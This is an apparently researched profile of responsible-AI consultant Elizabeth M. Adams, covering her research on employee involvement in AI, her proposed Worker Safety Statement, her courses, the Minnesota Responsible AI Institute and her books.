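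The likely scenarios include refunds, changed flights and discounts for people travelling to a funeral. If the airline's AI principles promise human involvement, the chatbot needs a way to pass a customer to an employee. The people it could affect include passengers who spend money because of its answers, and the staff who help those passengers when the answers are wrong. Asking about people's ability to thrive would draw attention to the grieving passenger, who may be too distressed to check one page against another.

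The airline could reduce the risks by making the chatbot quote the official policy, testing it on past customers' questions and deciding in advance who pays for its mistakes. Customer care staff should help design and test it, because they know which questions customers ask and which rules confuse them.

Brown University's *Why most AI deployments fail* (2026) describes a real case of this kind. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, which contradicted the airline's website. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal rejected the argument in February 2024. An employee who handled bereavement fares could easily have suggested testing the chatbot with that question.

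Adams's questions help a company find such problems but don't settle who decides what to do about them. If customer care staff want another month of testing and the finance department wants the savings now, somebody has to choose. Under shared leadership, it can be unclear who that is unless the company names someone.

### The doctoral research

Pepperdine Graziadio Business School's *Dr. Elizabeth M. Adams Named Visiting Scholar at Umeå University* confirms that she earned her DBA in 2024 and became a postdoctoral fellow there. Neither it nor her biographies give the title of her dissertation. The University of Minnesota lists the subject of the degree as "leadership of responsible AI". Adams was already using that phrase as a trademark in 2022, so she was researching an approach that she also sold. This kind of overlap is likely in a doctorate for working managers, but it gave her a commercial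 interest in finding that companies needed her framework.

Adams's doctoral research covered "Fortune 10 companies and startups", according to *Increase Engagement For Responsible AI Programs*, an episode of the podcast What's the BUZZ? in which she appeared. In the episode, she advises developing a vision for responsible AI, turning it into ethics statements, making sure employees know how these apply to their work, and giving people a way to raise concerns. The description of her 2024 SXSW session, *Whispers In the Code*, mentions difficulties with writing policy, competing definitions of responsible AI, and reaching the people AI might harm.

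In *Worker safety in the age of AI*, a February 2025 article for the technology services company Kyndryl, Adams described 51 interviews at 15 companies as her most recent research. She didn't say whether the interviews were part of her doctorate or came after it.

Many of the employees felt excluded from important conversations about AI. They believed they had a stake in their company's success and a duty to represent its customers, but they had no established way to raise concerns or offer ideas. One customer care employee could not answer a customer's questions about a chatbot the company was already using. The employee thought this happened because the company had not asked for their view.

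The article also refers to "more than 3,000 hours of transcripts", and Kyndryl repeats the number in its web version. That would be about 59 hours for each of the 51 interviews, which is not believable for ordinary research interviews. Adams most likely meant minutes, which would make the average interview about 59 minutes long, but she may have meant the time she spent on the analysis.

Interviews are a good way to find out how a problem arises. The chatbot example identifies a specific failure that a survey about trust in AI might have missed. But interviews with 51 people cannot show how common that failure is, particularly when the article doesn't say how Adams chose them, what jobs they held or how many felt excluded. People who agree to talk about responsible AI may also care about it more than their colleagues do. Adams's question, "How might you participate in Responsible AI practices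 if asked?", encourages people to imagine taking part, so their answers are weaker evidence that they would make time for it.

### Other research on employee involvement

Later work by Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, partly supports her findings. *When Companies Listen to Employees About AI, Everyone Benefits* presents two case studies from 2026. IBM interviewed employees about how they wanted to use AI in their jobs and found that they wanted clarity, support and a chance to shape it. EXL, a data and AI company with more than 65,000 employees, surveyed 5,500 of them about its rules for AI. Partnership on AI concluded that clear rules improved both compliance and innovation.

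The EXL survey was much larger than Adams's study, but the evidence has a different weakness. Partnership on AI interviewed two leaders at each company, and managers who can describe a feedback system well would still have difficulty knowing who was afraid to use it. Both companies also belonged to a program that Partnership on AI had helped to launch.

Partnership on AI has also spoken to workers directly. In its *Major Themes and Findings*, customer service agents in India described AI software that coaches them during calls and assesses their performance. AI supervised their work and was also a product they had to explain to customers, a position in which employees have more to lose by complaining.

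Responsible AI faces other obstacles besides the exclusion of employees. In *Perceptions of Agentic AI in Organizations*, Ackerman (2025) studied the experiences of AI professionals and emphasised the complexity of AI agents, which act with some independence, and of the many connected parts of responsible AI. Including more people won't remove that complexity, but it may reveal problems that specialists have missed.

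### The Worker Safety Statement

Adams's remedy is for a company to publish a Worker Safety Statement. By "safety" she means that employees can speak up without retaliation, contribute without exploitation and challenge the company's use of AI. She proposes four parts and suggests executives to take charge of most of them:

| Part of the statement | What the company would provide | Suggested owners |
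|---|---|---|
| Openness about AI | Its vision for AI, the reasons for each use, and an account of how it develops and governs its systems | No separate owner named |
| A path for feedback | A digital platform, groups that review policies, and teams from several departments that test systems before launch | Corporate affairs, the chief information officer and the head of human resources |
| Training | Courses that let employees understand AI systems and take part in decisions about them | The head of human resources and the chief technology officer |
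| Protection from retaliation | A safe environment for speaking up | The head of human resources, the general counsel and possibly employee representatives |

She also suggests an employee-led town hall with a formal representative. She thinks the statement can start out imperfect, because admitting its faults shows a willingness to improve.

Testing before launch is the most practical of these ideas. It would have given the customer care employee in her study a chance to learn about the chatbot and find its faults before a customer did. The protection from retaliation is harder to rely on because the human resources and legal departments would run it, and they also defend the company when an employee complains. Adams includes employee representatives only as a possibility. She doesn't report on any company that has adopted the statement, so its effect on trust is untested.

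Partnership on AI's *Opportunities for Impact* recommends that companies seek out established worker organisations so that employees can give honest views without fear of retaliation. It also recommends giving the people who work directly with AI the final say on decisions it supports, especially those that could affect their performance reviews.

German employees have legal rights of this kind. *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, from the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, explains that their elected works councils negotiate agreements with employers on matters such as scheduling and performance monitoring. An employer can withdraw a voluntary statement much more easily than it can abandon such an agreement. Adams had argued in Minneapolis that vendors could not be left to regulate themselves, but her Worker Safety Statement leaves employers to regulate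 themselves.

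## Teaching, speaking and the Minnesota Responsible AI Institute, 2023 to 2026

Adams was teaching the public about responsible AI before she finished her doctorate. She discussed the subject on Minnesota public radio in December 2023 and released an online course two months later. By 2026 she was also teaching at the University of Minnesota and had founded an institute to promote responsible AI in the state.

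### The LinkedIn course

Adams's *Leading Responsible AI in Organizations* (2024) is a 39-minute video course on LinkedIn Learning. It is for leaders who need to get product builders, data scientists and marketing staff working together on responsible AI. The course counts toward professional certificates from Microsoft and LinkedIn Learning.

Class Central, a directory of online courses, lists an introduction and twelve lessons, which makes each about three minutes long. That is enough time to explain why a company should follow the rules on AI, but not how to do it. Many lessons cover standard topics, such as data governance, transparency, regulation and security. Another presents employees as partners in a company's AI work, the central idea of her doctoral research. The last treats sustainability as an ethical obligation, a theme she later took up at her institute.

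According to Adams's biography for a May 2025 talk, more than 30,000 learners had completed the course. AI Speakers Agency's profile gives a figure of only 7,000 leaders for her courses and lectures combined, so that figure is probably older. Only 566 learners rated the course, giving it an average of 4.5 out of 5.

### Courses at the University of Minnesota

Adams teaches two business courses at the university that have no prerequisites, so students don't need to know how to program.

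The first covers algorithmic bias, fairness, transparency and accountability, according to the University of Minnesota's *Ethical AI and Data Privacy in Business*. It also covers the main privacy laws of the European Union and California, and how to comply with them when designing and using AI. California's law lets people ask a company to delete their personal information but, as in the Everalbum case, deleting the data doesn't by itself change a model already trained on it.

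Fairness is harder to turn into a rule. Suppose that 60 of every 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of every 100 in another. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people, but its approval rates would be unequal. If it approved 50 from each group instead, it would turn down ten people who would have repaid and lend to ten who would not. A business has to decide which kind of equality it wants before it can test whether its software is fair.

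The second course, the University of Minnesota's *AI Project Management*, is closer to Adams's original profession. It presents a practical framework for running an AI project from the first idea through deployment and maintenance. Students learn to define a project's scope, manage the changes it brings and judge whether it succeeded, and they practise on case studies.

The course covers return on investment as one measure of a project's success. It is the gain from a project minus its cost, divided by the cost. If a system costs $200,000 and saves $260,000 in staff time, the return is 30%. If the company also spends $50,000 on checking the system's output and correcting its mistakes, the return falls to 4%. Leaving out these maintenance costs can make a marginal project look good.

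Adams shares this course with Loreal Jiles, a management accountant who also holds a Pepperdine DBA. Jiles wrote rules for using automation in part of the finance department at the oil company BP, and her experience suits the financial side of the course. The university also lists Adams as an instructor for a special topics course but does not give its subject.

### Pepperdine and Umeå

After her doctorate, Adams stayed at Pepperdine as a postdoctoral fellow. In May 2025 she went to Umeå University in northern Sweden as a visiting scholar at its AI Policy Lab. The university set up the lab to study how governance and policy can address AI's effects on people and society. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI who has served on expert panels for the EU and UNESCO, leads the lab.

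Adams's stay began on 5 May. One notice from Pepperdine Graziadio Business School gave the end date as 11 June, while another, *Elizabeth Adams Secures Prestigious Visiting Scholar Appointment at Umeå University*, gave it as 14 June. She was to lead workshops, join seminars with the lab's researchers and meet local organisations in her final week. She was also to help write the syllabus for a new course, "Leading Responsible AI", whose title nearly matches that of her LinkedIn course. Both notices describe plans for the visit rather than its results, and neither says which university would offer the course or when.

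Adams gave her public talk on 9 May, in a Friday lunchtime series on AI. In the abstract, she traced her path from curiosity about AI bias, through policy change, to research on employees. She called "Connecting Minnesotans to Responsible AI" the next opportunity, and said she was helping the state prepare to adopt responsible AI practices. She didn't mention a state agency or a contract, so "the state" may mean its people and businesses.

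### The Minnesota Responsible AI Institute

The biography for the Umeå talk also described Adams as chief engagement officer of the Minnesota Responsible AI Institute. This is the earliest dated reference to the institute, which must have existed at least in name by May 2025. Later biographies call her its founder, and the author's note for her 2026 memoir gives both titles. The titles are compatible, but "chief engagement officer" suggests that the institute has other officers, and none of her biographies names any.

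Little else about the institute is public. It is unclear whether it is a nonprofit, a company or a project of EMA Advisory, who pays for it, and whether anyone besides Adams works there. There is no evidence that it is a state body or a university research centre, though its name could suggest either.

Adams's Umeå biography credits her with two programs at the institute, a framework called G.U.I.D.E. and an initiative called Career P.A.T.H.S. Together they are meant to align an organisation's goals with responsible AI principles and workforce development. Her biographies don't explain what the letters stand for or which steps a company would follow, so it is unclear whether G.U.I.D.E. differs from her earlier framework, Leadership of Responsible AI, or is a new name for part of it.

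The institute's most distinctive idea is to connect AI with natural resources and jobs, which Adams sums up as "Responsible AI equals a Better Minnesota". She offers training that "links the protection of natural resources to career development" and expects it to strengthen the state's economy.

The connection could be practical. Data centres use electricity and often water, so a county considering one needs people who can estimate how much it would use and check its actual use later. Conservation agencies could also use AI to look for pollution in satellite images of lakes, which would create work for people who understand both the software and the lakes. Someone trained for either job would earn a living by protecting a natural resource.

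Adams also compares looking after AI to managing natural resources, according to the notes for *Harnessing AI Responsibly* (2025), an episode of the podcast Conversations on Applied AI in which she appeared. The comparison may encourage leaders to think about the long term, but it doesn't by itself save water or create jobs. To show that its practical work is effective, the institute would need to report whom it has trained and what work they found. It doesn't appear to have published such figures.

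### The trade mission to Switzerland and Germany

In November 2025 Adams joined a trade mission led by Governor Tim Walz. The delegation visited Zürich, Düsseldorf and Berlin to promote Minnesota's exports and attract investment, according to the Office of Governor Tim Walz's *Governor Walz Weekly Briefing* (2025). Its members came from medical technology, clean technology, food and agriculture, and higher education. Red River Farm Network's *Minnesota Trade Mission Targets Switzerland Germany* (2025) reported that the delegation had nearly 70 members and that tariffs were a frequent topic.

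AI was a small part of the trip. ZHAW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, hosted the governor's wife, Gwen Walz, in Winterthur and named the institute as one of the delegation's two key Minnesota institutions. The other was Minnesota State University, Mankato, which wanted to learn more about robotics and industrial AI. This is the best evidence of the institute's activity that doesn't come from Adams's own biographies, although ZHAW said only that the institute promotes ethical and responsible AI.

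The delegates also learned about Switzerland's dual education system, in which apprentices split their time between an employer and a vocational school. The model is relevant to an institute concerned with careers because apprentices could learn to use and question AI systems on the job. ZHAW did not report any agreement with the institute. According to the Meetup event notice, Adams was due to speak in St. Paul after the trip about what Minnesota could learn from other countries' approaches to AI.

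### Talks and broadcasts

In December 2023, MPR News host Angela Davis interviewed Adams on the radio. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or video on request, had become widely familiar that year. *An ethical, responsible approach to AI* introduced the interview with concerns about deepfakes and the question of whether AI could transform lives ethically. Davis then asked Adams what people should pay attention to and how they could stay informed.

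Adams later gave Johnson a calm account of what generative AI had changed. She said companies had used algorithms for years, and people had downloaded apps without reading the privacy terms. "The difference now is that more people have access to generative AI." Her account is right about privacy, since phones and social media were collecting personal data long before chatbots. But it leaves out another change, that anyone can now produce a convincing fake in minutes.

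In her 2024 TEDx talk, "Responsible AI Now for a Just Tomorrow", she argued for properly representing communities of colour and other vulnerable groups in AI. (TEDx events are organised locally and independently under licence from TED.) She returned to the subject in the November 2025 podcast episode, whose topics included the danger of "becoming invisible" as AI systems make decisions about people's lives.

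This can happen in lending. A lender's software may judge applicants by their past borrowing, so it has no data on a woman who has always paid in cash. If the lender turns her down, it never finds out that she would have repaid the loan. Its records won't show the mistake, so a later model trained on them will have no data that would lead it to treat people like her differently.

In Audible's *The Conversation with Dr. Elizabeth M. Adams*, the first episode of a podcast series for employees and employers, Adams uses "Rose, Thorn, and Bud" to balance optimism and risk when discussing AI at work. In this common workshop exercise, a rose is something that is going well, a thorn is a problem and a bud is a promising possibility. The exercise gives nervous employees an easy way to mention a problem. For software that writes up doctors' appointments, the rose might be more time with patients, the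 thorn an invented symptom and the bud a summary in the patient's own language.

The risks Adams describes are bias, surveillance, loss of privacy and the exclusion of people from decisions that affect them. The published accounts of her talks and interviews include no statement on whether much more capable AI could escape human control, so they don't show whether she dismisses that possibility or worries about it.

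### Books

*Little A.I. and Peety*, one of the two children's books she published in 2021, is about using technology safely. According to her Umeå biography, she has written four children's books in all.

Her first book for adults, *In the Age of Artificial Intelligence: Choosing Purpose Before Code* (Adams, 2026), came out on 13 March 2026 under her own imprint, EMA Books. It is a 198-page memoir, though an earlier version of the title, which began with "Leading in the Age", sounded more like a management guide.

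"I couldn't write an AI framework book," she told Johnson. She first needed to get out everything that had built up in her while finding her own way in the field. She calls the result a lyrical memoir, by which she means that it is expressive, emotional and not chronological. The science fiction writer Octavia Butler gave her the idea that people must write themselves into their own stories, and she refused to separate her work from her identity as a Black woman from St. Paul.

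The memoir's form suits her view that AI reflects the people who make decisions about it. But because it sets chronology aside, it is unlikely to fill the gaps her biographies leave about her career.

Adams returned to practical advice within two months, publishing a 118-page companion workbook for leaders in May 2026, with exercises to do alone or in teams. In it she asks what problem an AI project would solve, who benefits, who might be affected and how the decision reflects the organisation's values. These are close to the questions she gave Grove in 2022, but here she puts more weight on the question that comes first, "Why are we building this?" A team that answers it honestly may decide not to build the system, which costs much less if they decide before spending the money.

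### Awards and current roles

Of Adams's awards, her profiles most often mention her place on Forbes's 2021 list of "15 AI Ethics Leaders Showing the World the Way of the Future". The University of Minnesota also lists the RAISE 2022 Leading Individual Award and the 2025 She Shapes AI Thought Leadership in AI Award, and calls her a LinkedIn Top Voice. These honours show that people in the field knew of her work, but her profiles don't explain what the judges assessed.

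The profiles are less reliable about her current jobs. AI Speakers Agency still presents her as Paravision's chief AI ethics advisor and a Stanford affiliate, but her biographies from 2025 and 2026 list neither role as current.

| Role | Latest evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instructor, University of Minnesota | Course listing from November 2026 | Current |
| Founder and head of EMA Advisory | Workbook published by the firm in May 2026 | Very likely current |
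| Founder and chief engagement officer, Minnesota Responsible AI Institute | Author's note for the memoir, March 2026 | Probably current |
| Postdoctoral fellow, Pepperdine | Notices of her 2025 visit to Umeå | Unclear |
| Visiting scholar, Umeå University | The same notices | Ended in June 2025 |
| Advisor to Paravision | Undated speaker profile | Probably ended |
| Affiliate, Stanford HAI | Undated speaker profile | Probably ended |

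The Pepperdine fellowship may have ended too. On the page for the course Adams and Jiles share, the University of Minnesota describes Jiles, but not Adams, as a postdoctoral fellow at Pepperdine.
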